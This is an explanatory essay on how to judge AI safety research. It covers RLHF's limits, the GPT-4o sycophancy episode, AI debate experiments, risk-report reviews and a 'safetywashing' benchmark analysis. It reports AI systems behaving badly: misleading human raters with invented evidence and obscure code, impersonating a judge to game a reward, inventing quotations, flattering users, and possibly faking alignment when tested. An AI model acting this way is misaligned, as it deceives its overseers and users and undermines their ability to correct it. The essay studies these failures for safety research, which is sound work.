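He argued that the first papers were worthwhile because people would need to learn RLHF eventually, and starting early would give the techniques more time to mature. He wasn't sure what better experiments the researchers could have done at the time. A funder could therefore reasonably have supported the 2017 paper and rejected a 2022 proposal to make RLHF somewhat cheaper. The early work showed that the method was practical, but by 2022 greater efficiency would not have removed the main obstacles.

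### What has gone wrong

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF's flaws into tractable problems, which a better version of RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method. It classes careless rating as tractable, and the difficulty of judging very hard tasks as fundamental, along with the fact that models can mislead raters. In one study it cites, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model.

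Other safeguards can compensate for a fundamental problem with RLHF. Casper and colleagues recommend using several safeguards with different weaknesses, but they warn that this may be hard because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

One flaw comes from using comparisons at all, because they record which option won but not by how much. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that a rater always values at 1, and an action B that the rater values at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that can't tell the cases apart will give A the higher reward. More worryingly, an action that is slightly better than the alternative 99 times in 100 and catastrophic the other time would win 99% of its comparisons.

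Raters also disagree with each other and with researchers. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% across these comparisons. Standard methods treat the disagreement as noise, so training favors the majority's preference even when the minority has a good reason to disagree.

#### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could compare people's approval with actual correctness. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid both groups more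 for correct judgments.

On the reading task, with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, RLHF raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model designed for the task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tried. A probe had detected deliberately planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

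Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later reanalysed the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. The training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the passages at all. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original paper's lead author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help.

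The large increases that Wen and colleagues measured are therefore poor estimates of what RLHF does in a well-built system. They are better evidence of what can happen when the reward comes from a judge who can't check the answer, which is Shlegeris's oversight problem. Even that evidence may be fragile. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling as it had in their rerun of the original setup.

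#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

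OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results from users over the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

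This failure occurred in a real product, so the evidence doesn't depend on whether a laboratory experiment was realistic. It is less clear how much ordinary RLHF was to blame. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and a user clicking a thumbs-up is doing something different from a paid rater comparing two answers under detailed instructions. Still, the basic mechanism was familiar from 2017, when the robot hand won approval by appearing to grasp an object. Early research had exposed the danger, as Christiano hoped it would, yet eight years later OpenAI released an update without testing for a well-known form of it.

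### Human feedback in 2026

Human feedback now gets a smaller share of attention in model training than it did in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", alongside training on examples and on tasks with automatic checks. According to Lambert, human preferences mostly shape a model's style and other hard-to-specify qualities, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

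Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how post-training has changed. InstructGPT was trained in a single sequence, first on examples, then with a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning had become central to training models such as DeepSeek's R1. In 2026, some developers train many specialist models and merge them back into one. Outsiders can't say exactly how much human feedback goes into the most advanced models, but when OpenAI described its GPT-4o update, it said its rewards took into account whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules, as well as whether users liked them.

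Automatic checks solve part of the oversight problem, because a program that checks sums will reject a wrong one however confidently the model presents it. But a check can be too easy to pass. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the model only had to pass two simple tests to earn its reward. Developers still have no automatic way to check whether advice on a divorce is good or a plan for a company is sensible.

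Automatic rewards also don't fix the catastrophe problem, since a treacherous model can solve mathematics problems as well as a trustworthy one. In 2022, Shlegeris suggested that training a model only on automatic rewards and hoping it turned out aligned might be an even worse plan than RLHF with feedback from unaided people.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

RLHF trains a model to avoid outputs that look bad to people, but some bad outputs look fine. Critics therefore worry that the method removes the visible signs of misalignment without fixing its cause. Researchers would then have fewer visible failures to study, and developers might feel safer than they should. Shlegeris agrees that superficially aligned models will probably fool some researchers and policymakers.

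Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to see the symptoms. They can also train a model on feedback from a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He thinks RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the worst failures, such as a model that misleads its overseers. He also doesn't think avoiding RLHF would force companies to find deeper solutions, because he expects they would try many other superficial fixes first or adopt RLHF later. Shlegeris similarly argues that a little RLHF is enough to make a model look aligned, so a boycott by safety researchers would have changed little.

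This is a good defence of RLHF as a research tool, but it is less reassuring about the companies that use it. In the GPT-4o case, most of OpenAI's measurements looked fine, and the company overruled the few testers whose impressions suggested a problem. Researchers may be able to produce the hidden failure in a laboratory, but that protects users only if developers look for it before release.

Christiano also accepts that most of the benefits he claims would disappear if training models on human judgments were impractical. But he thinks the known arguments against this approach mainly concern systems above human level, and that nobody knows how far above it the difficulties become fatal. He also considers it an open question whether models will become deceptive despite simple countermeasures, because he thinks the existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify 90% confidence over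 50%. Critics who are much more confident that the approach will fail will see less value in RLHF as a first step. Some of them also argue that RLHF sped up AI by making it more profitable, but whether it did depends on what would have happened without RLHF.

Despite his more hopeful view, Christiano doesn't support every project that improves RLHF. He favors work on preventing rare but very serious failures and on getting correct answers where human judges can't easily check them. He also wants researchers to fix clear cases where a model knows something it isn't telling its users, and to create small laboratory examples of models turning against their overseers. Each of these projects starts from an important failure and tries to address it, and he expects any research in the area to be justified this way. Without that justification, he writes, people should reject "a vague association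 between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress.'"

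## The steps between a research result and lower risk

The kind of justification Christiano asks for is usually called a *theory of change*, a term from charity work and public policy. It means the stated steps by which a research result is supposed to reduce harm. A charity that hands out mosquito nets, for example, assumes that people will hang them up and that the local mosquitoes bite at night. If either assumption is wrong, the charity can deliver every net and still prevent very little malaria.

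An AI safety result usually lowers risk only if five premises hold: the threat is real, the result is true, it carries over to more capable systems, developers accept the tradeoffs and adopt it, and it arrives in time. Even if each premise is fairly likely, it can be unlikely that all five hold.

Real incidents are the best evidence of a threat, followed by experiments in realistic settings and then by arguments. The case for a threat often fails because the experiment behind it was too artificial. If researchers reward a small model for switching off its monitor and it does so, the result is unsurprising, and they have learned little about whether an ordinary agent would do the same.

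A result is easier to believe once a second team has reproduced it or checked its code. When Chandna and colleagues checked Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment, they found serious faults.

Researchers can test whether a method will carry over to more capable models by trying it on a series of models of increasing capability. A steady benefit across the series is encouraging, but the trend may break when models gain a new ability, such as recognising when they are being tested.

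Whether developers adopt a method depends partly on its cost. Google could use probes in Gemini because they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. Developers would need much stronger evidence, or a legal requirement, to adopt a method that doubled that cost or made the model refuse harmless requests. The best evidence that developers will adopt a method is that one already uses it in a product. A common failure at this step is a well-received paper that no developer acts on.

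Finally, a result can come too late, after developers have built the dangerous system, or so early that nobody can test it properly. One way to think about timing is to ask which safety methods developers would use if AI capabilities jumped unexpectedly next month.

### How debate is supposed to work

AI debate is a good agenda to follow through all five premises because researchers have been testing it for eight years. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers while a person decides who wins. The threat it addresses is Shlegeris's oversight problem. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-line program with a subtle security hole. A reviewer would probably miss the hole, but a second model rewarded for exposing it could direct the reviewer to the right line.

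The theoretical argument for debate comes from the study of how much computation different problems require. A judge with limited computing time can check only fairly simple claims alone, but could settle any problem in a much larger class, PSPACE, by watching two perfect debaters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a later theoretical study, calls this a promising analogy.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an answer depends on a calculation with a million steps, too many for the judge to check. One debater states the result at the halfway point, and the other says which half contains an error. They then split that half in the same way, and so on. Since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, twenty rounds reduce the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check.

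Debate works only if the honest debater can find the error in the other side's argument. A dishonest debater may make an argument so tangled that the opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes some progress on it.

The original theory also assumed an unrealistic amount of computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that it let the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 50, that could mean $2^{50}$ steps, or about a million billion. Their protocols need only a polynomial number, which might be $50^3$, or 125,000. These results repair part of the theory, but they apply to debaters who play as well as possible, which training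 may not produce.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims that a developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to show: the model has become good at debating, good debating makes it mostly honest, it stays about as honest after release, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

### What the debate experiments found

The 2018 paper included a small experiment in which the judge, a neural network, was given only six pixels from each image of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. This showed that debate could work in a setting where nobody could mislead the judge with words.

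Experiments with language gave less consistent results. Several teams used questions about long passages that the judge had not read. In the earliest of these experiments, one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported better results with skilled human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not show the same benefit.

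In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no such gain. This supports the central idea behind debate, although the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate gave no comparable benefit in most settings and sometimes reduced accuracy. That is a problem for adoption because AI judges would be far cheaper for developers than human ones.

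Most of these experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge at the time of the decision. The 2018 proposal was to use debate in training, where debaters have many thousands of attempts to learn what wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge.

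In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge voted eight times, and the solver and critic were each rewarded according to their share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

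Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It began adding remarks that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained close to its peak.

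The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, and they are probably right. A developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

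Some of the debating was poor. When critiques could be any length, the critic won on almost every problem by writing long ones, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply almost made up for the weaker judge, but the solver also started using capital letters and making accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They note that another team's similar experiment produced more accurate solutions but also a critic that misled the judge.

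Other evidence suggests that the critic has to know something the judge doesn't. Kenton and colleagues report that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether debate will carry over, and when

These results make it plausible that debate can improve training, but the remaining premises are weaker. Kenton and colleagues' judge and debaters were similar models, and a person judging a far more intelligent system might fail in different ways. Their tests were also limited to mathematics. A developer with correct answers would use them, as the 77.3% result shows. Debate is therefore most valuable on tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research, where it is much harder to measure whether debate works.

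Christiano later wrote that he had expected debate and related methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but that he "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude", meaning the models had to be roughly a hundred times larger. He regards this as a serious argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for better models and meanwhile studied something that worked on small ones. The early theory may still have saved time later, but a funder who expected useful experiments in 2019 would have been disappointed.

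By August 2026, researchers at a leading company had used debate to train a capable model, in an experiment rather than for a released product. Kenton and colleagues call the results "an encouraging early step". Debate training made the software more complicated and needed more steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch of training examples taught the model to write solutions. A company might accept these drawbacks if debate clearly improved results on tasks without automatic checks, but nobody has yet demonstrated that at this scale.

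### How hard alignment is

The value of debate also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, drew a graph with three curves, each showing a different view of how likely each level of difficulty is. The levels run from trivial, through inventing the steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, to impossible.

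Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, discusses the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He puts the problem at the steam-engine level or below if developers only have to find visible misbehaviour and train it away, which he expects them to manage. But he thinks the Apollo level is still very possible, and that the good behaviour of current models is little evidence against it.

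His main reason is that the hardest problems had not yet appeared. In 2025, people could still judge what a model had done by reading a record of its work, though they sometimes wanted another model's help with a long one. They could also recognise the misaligned models they had found, which often wrote down their bad intentions. People might not be able to do either with a system smarter than its overseers.

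Hubinger is most worried about training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, as a chief executive does. Such tasks reward gaining money and influence, and enough training on them could produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to fake good behaviour until its developers released it, as in Shlegeris's catastrophe problem. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He put the chance that pretraining alone would produce a dangerous model at 5–10%, and by late 2025 he had lowered that figure to 1–5%.

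If alignment is easy, debate adds little, because ordinary human ratings would catch most of the errors that matter. If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo program, debate could be one of the most useful agendas, provided it works when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. If alignment is as hard as P versus NP, debate might at best help people get some reliable work out of AI systems before it failed. Two funders who agree about the results of every debate experiment could therefore still disagree about whether to pay for the next one if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

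Even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone has to apply the solution. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, disputes his confidence about the easier levels on the grounds that governments and developers don't take the risk of extinction seriously enough. If that is right, a cheap method that developers will use may reduce risk more than a better one that they won't.

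### Whether most research avoids the hard part

Nate Soares argues that most research plans never confront the central difficulty. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does, so methods that worked until then would stop working. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, compares the field to someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. He thinks researchers drift towards problems on which they can make visible progress and give little attention to the ones most likely to be fatal.

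Christiano's defence of RLHF, that fields progress by solving real problems one at a time, is also a reply to this charge. Research on debate gives this argument some support. Kenton and colleagues trained their model using a judge's verdicts as rewards, an approach that grew out of RLHF, to fix a failure that had first appeared in RLHF. Researchers who worked only on the final problem would have had neither the tools nor a clear example of the failure.

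But this reply assumes that the hard problem will appear in a mild form first, and that people will have time to learn from it. Soares expects a more abrupt change. If he is right, ten years of steady progress on visible failures could leave developers unprepared for the hard problem. The disagreement is partly about whether the worst failures give early warnings, which researchers can study.

Hubinger suggests creating the warnings deliberately. Researchers can train "model organisms", which are models with a flaw built in, and then try to detect or remove the flaw. They can check their results because they know which flaw they installed. He particularly wants this done for models trained on long tasks, before the problem appears by itself. This is a sensible answer to both sides because it addresses the hard part and still produces experiments. However, a flaw that researchers install may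 be easier to remove than one that develops naturally.

He also supports using AI systems to do much of the alignment research, but he doesn't think this justifies postponing the hard problems. Developers would first have to align those systems and understand the problems well enough to judge their work. They might also have too little time if they waited until the end.

### Research without a plan

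Ngo objects to demanding a theory of change at all. Because the effects of research are so hard to predict, he thinks the demand steers curious people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have named the uses of their theories before developing them, and he suggests they would have done even worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years.

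But Newton and Darwin are two of the most successful scientists in history. A fair test of curiosity would include all the curious people who spent decades on ideas that led nowhere, and nobody has a list of them. In the discussion that followed, one researcher replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

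Ngo was responding to an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which does leave room for curiosity. The team limits the time spent exploring and then checks the findings on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. For example, a funder could give two researchers six months to investigate anything odd they notice inside a model. They would then have to use what they had learned to predict the model's behaviour on new questions better than someone who had only read its earlier answers. If they couldn't, they would need a good argument for another six months.

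A six-month review would stop some projects that would eventually have succeeded. Darwin would have failed one, since he spent about twenty years developing his theory before he published it. A funder can reasonably make a few exceptions for unusually promising people or ideas, but treating every unfocused project as an exception would be a mistake, particularly if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years.

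### When risk is low because models are weak

A low level of risk doesn't show that any theory of change has worked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument.

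Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In March, METR (2026) had raised a related concern about an earlier Anthropic report, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

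METR's October review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report, so it is an expert opinion on the company's argument, not a new test of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A hypothetical calculation shows what this means for giving research credit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance that it would be able to if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is

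$$0.10 \times 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.05\%$$

Better safeguards that fail only 25% of the time would lower the risk by 0.025 percentage points. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, the risk with the old safeguards is 2.5%, and the same improvement lowers it by 1.25 points, fifty times as much.

The team that built the better safeguards would therefore deserve little credit for today's low risk, but its work could still be very valuable if the safeguards held up against the later model. Researchers who measure capabilities don't make the current model safer, but they can tell a developer when a model's weakness is no longer a good reason to think the risk is low. That may happen soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was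 low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

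## Whether a method improves safety more than capability

More capable models are safer in some respects even if nobody has worked on their safety. For example, they misread fewer instructions and repeat fewer common myths. A team that spends two years improving scores on such measures may only achieve sooner what the next large model would have achieved anyway. Some researchers therefore ask for *differential safety progress*, meaning safety improvements beyond those that general gains in capability would bring.

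A rough way to estimate it is to subtract the improvement that usually comes with a given gain in capability:

$$\text{differential gain} = \Delta S - b\,\Delta C$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the change in a safety score, $\Delta C$ is the change in a capability score, and $b$ is the number of safety points that usually come with each capability point. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 for a test of truthfulness. A method that adds 6 points of truthfulness and 8 points of capability has a differential gain of 2, because the extra capability would normally have brought 4 of those 6 points. A method that adds only 3 points of truthfulness and does not change capability has a larger differential gain, 3.

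Sometimes $b$ is negative. For example, if models usually lose half a point of resistance to flattery for each point of capability they gain, a method that keeps resistance constant while capability rises by 8 points has a differential gain of 4.

### Questions to ask about a paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that safety researchers should measure how a method changes both safety and capability. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) They reason that capability has mixed effects on safety. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it is also more useful to someone planning an attack. If a method raises safety and capability together, its effect on total risk is unclear.

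Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike those it learned from. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones were also better at detecting anomalies. A method that raised accuracy therefore improved detection too, but made the classifier no safer than it would have become by default. They found that researchers could also improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy, and they count only this kind of improvement as clear progress on safety.

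They also wrote 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. One is how the work might speed up general capabilities. Another is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do the task, since smarter models will probably improve at such tasks anyway. A third is whether the method makes a system less capable or less profitable, which would discourage companies from adopting it.

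The answers to these questions can conflict. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it, makes the classifier harder to attack but less accurate on normal images and considerably more expensive to train. It therefore does very well on the balance between safety and capability, but the lower accuracy and added expense are also why most image classifiers in real use do without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika note. A funder who looked only at the balance would overrate it.

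Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the questionnaire for five papers, including some of their own. For one of these, on whether agents behave morally in text adventure games, they admitted that they had made a popular software library run language models faster, but considered this minor because other tools gave similar speedups. Researchers are grading their own work, so the questionnaire is more useful for prompting honest authors to think than for giving a funder independent evidence.

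They were also wary of training on human preferences. People prefer smarter assistants, so training a model on their ratings of summaries and code may mostly make it more capable. They also rejected the argument for building stronger models in order to study them, because other people were already advancing capabilities and safety researchers could use the results.

### Measuring how far safety scores follow capability

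Both men later worked on *Safetywashing*, the 2024 study in which Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to benchmarks. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not anyone means to mislead. If a benchmark score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They did the same separately for 27 base models. They put the scores in a matrix $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.

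They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its total on that combination:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3% among base models, which suggests that "general capability" is a reasonable description of most of what these tests have in common.

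Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety score, after reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. This correlation is 100% if the two scores rank the models in the same order, about 0% if the rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

Five invented models show how this works:

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Flattery resistance |
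|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | −2.12 | 30 | 50 | 85 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.35 | 45 | 35 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 0.35 | 55 | 65 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2.12 | 75 | 40 | 60 |

With only two capability tests that rise together, the first principal component gives each the same weight, $1/\sqrt{2}$. Model A is 1.5 standard deviations below average on both, so its capability score is $(-1.5 - 1.5)/\sqrt{2}$, or −2.12. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C have changed places. Each of them is therefore one rank out, and with $d$ as the difference in ranks and $n$ as the number of models, the correlation is

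$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

The same formula gives 0.1 for jailbreak resistance and −0.8 for flattery resistance. A company that replaced model A with model E could accurately report a large gain in truthfulness without having worked on it, and would probably not mention that the new model resists flattery less.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure similar skills. Their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is above that level tracks capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does.

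### Results by area

The main results for chat models were:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
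| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resistance to altered text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human-written prompts | −31.4% |
| | Automated attacks (TAP) | −42.8% |
| Lack of dangerous knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

The two benchmarks of human preference are especially relevant to RLHF because they measure roughly what it trains for. In MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations by criteria meant to match people's preferences. In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. MT-Bench scores correlated 79.8% with the amount of computing used in training, so that amount alone was a good predictor of how "aligned" a model would appear.

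Some of the negative results are also easy to explain. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and a model gets a higher safety score for knowing less. More capable models tend to know more about these subjects, as they do about most things, so they score lower. Nobody could pass off greater capability as safety progress on this benchmark, so Ren and colleagues don't consider it prone to safetywashing.

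Bias benchmarks mostly had low correlations with capability, but the two halves of one benchmark, BBQ, gave very different results. BBQ's ambiguous questions test whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer. The other questions supply that information, and their correlation with capability was 76.8%. BBQ's creators meant this second half only as a comparison, yet Ren and colleagues report that developers such as Google DeepMind have presented it as a safety measure.

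The choice of formula mattered just as much for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. On yes-or-no questions, however, their Brier scores are

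$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$$

A more accurate model gets a lower (better) Brier score, so it appears better calibrated even when it isn't. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration with Brier scores, but only 20.1% when they used a measure that leaves out the effect of accuracy.

### Good arguments on both sides

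Ren and colleagues give plausible arguments for and against working on several areas. One argument for working on adversarial robustness is that optical illusions fool intelligent people, so greater intelligence won't remove this kind of weakness. The opposing argument is that a superintelligent system would be unlikely to be fooled by a few altered pixels. The data supported neither side consistently, because more capable models did better on altered text but slightly worse against jailbreaks.

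Ren and colleagues conclude that such arguments poorly predict which benchmarks are distinct from capability. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the correlations. They wrote out the arguments themselves, labeled them "dubious" in the headings, and didn't ask anyone to predict a correlation before it was known. A fairer test would be to ask researchers to forecast the results for twenty new benchmarks, then score their forecasts.

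At least one of the arguments fits the evidence rather well. The argument is that sociopaths can understand morality without acting on it, so a model might too. Moral knowledge did rise with capability, while sycophancy got worse. Ren and colleagues noticed the difference between knowledge and behaviour, but warned readers not to rely on it without measurements.

Other arguments concern future systems, such as an AI that keeps its skills in a new situation but doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended. Correlations among chat models from 2024 can't settle those arguments.

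### Why a correlation is not a test of a method

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the study to other safety researchers, and one reader raised a serious objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers of newer models may also have done more safety training. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not persist in more capable models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

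Base models have had no fine-tuning, so their results partly answer the objection. Among them, capability still had a correlation of 69.7% with TruthfulQA and 64.2% with MT-Bench, so safety training can't fully explain those two correlations. But for human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models, so fine-tuning probably does change how this kind of safety varies with capability.

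RLHF shows how a correlation can hide a method's effect. Fine-tuning InstructGPT raised people's ratings of its output more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Two years later, preference scores closely followed capability among chat models. But all of those models had already been fine-tuned in some way, so the correlation mostly reflects the remaining differences between them and doesn't show that fine-tuning had little effect.

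The same point applies to much of the research on debate. Scalable oversight experiments have used QuALITY's questions about long passages, and a more capable model will answer more of them correctly. But an experiment that compares the same judge with and without a debate can still show whether debate helps. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular, because developers can raise the score more easily by raising capability. This is a good reason to distrust a company's announcement, but it doesn't justify rejecting a controlled experiment.

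The correlations also depend on which models researchers include. In the conference version of their paper, Ren and colleagues used 22 chat models and a slightly different set of capability benchmarks. The strongest results barely changed, but the correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions was +29% instead of −37.3%. A correlation of 80% therefore deserves some trust from a funder, but the sign of one near 30% is weak evidence.

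Ren and colleagues concede that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that graded models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. A problem can also be important when the correlation is high, because rankings don't show whether the scores are good enough. Suppose each larger model acts safely more often than the last, and the best does so 99% of the time. The correlation is perfect, but an agent that uses the best model and takes 10,000 actions a day still takes 100 unsafe ones.

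### Newer models

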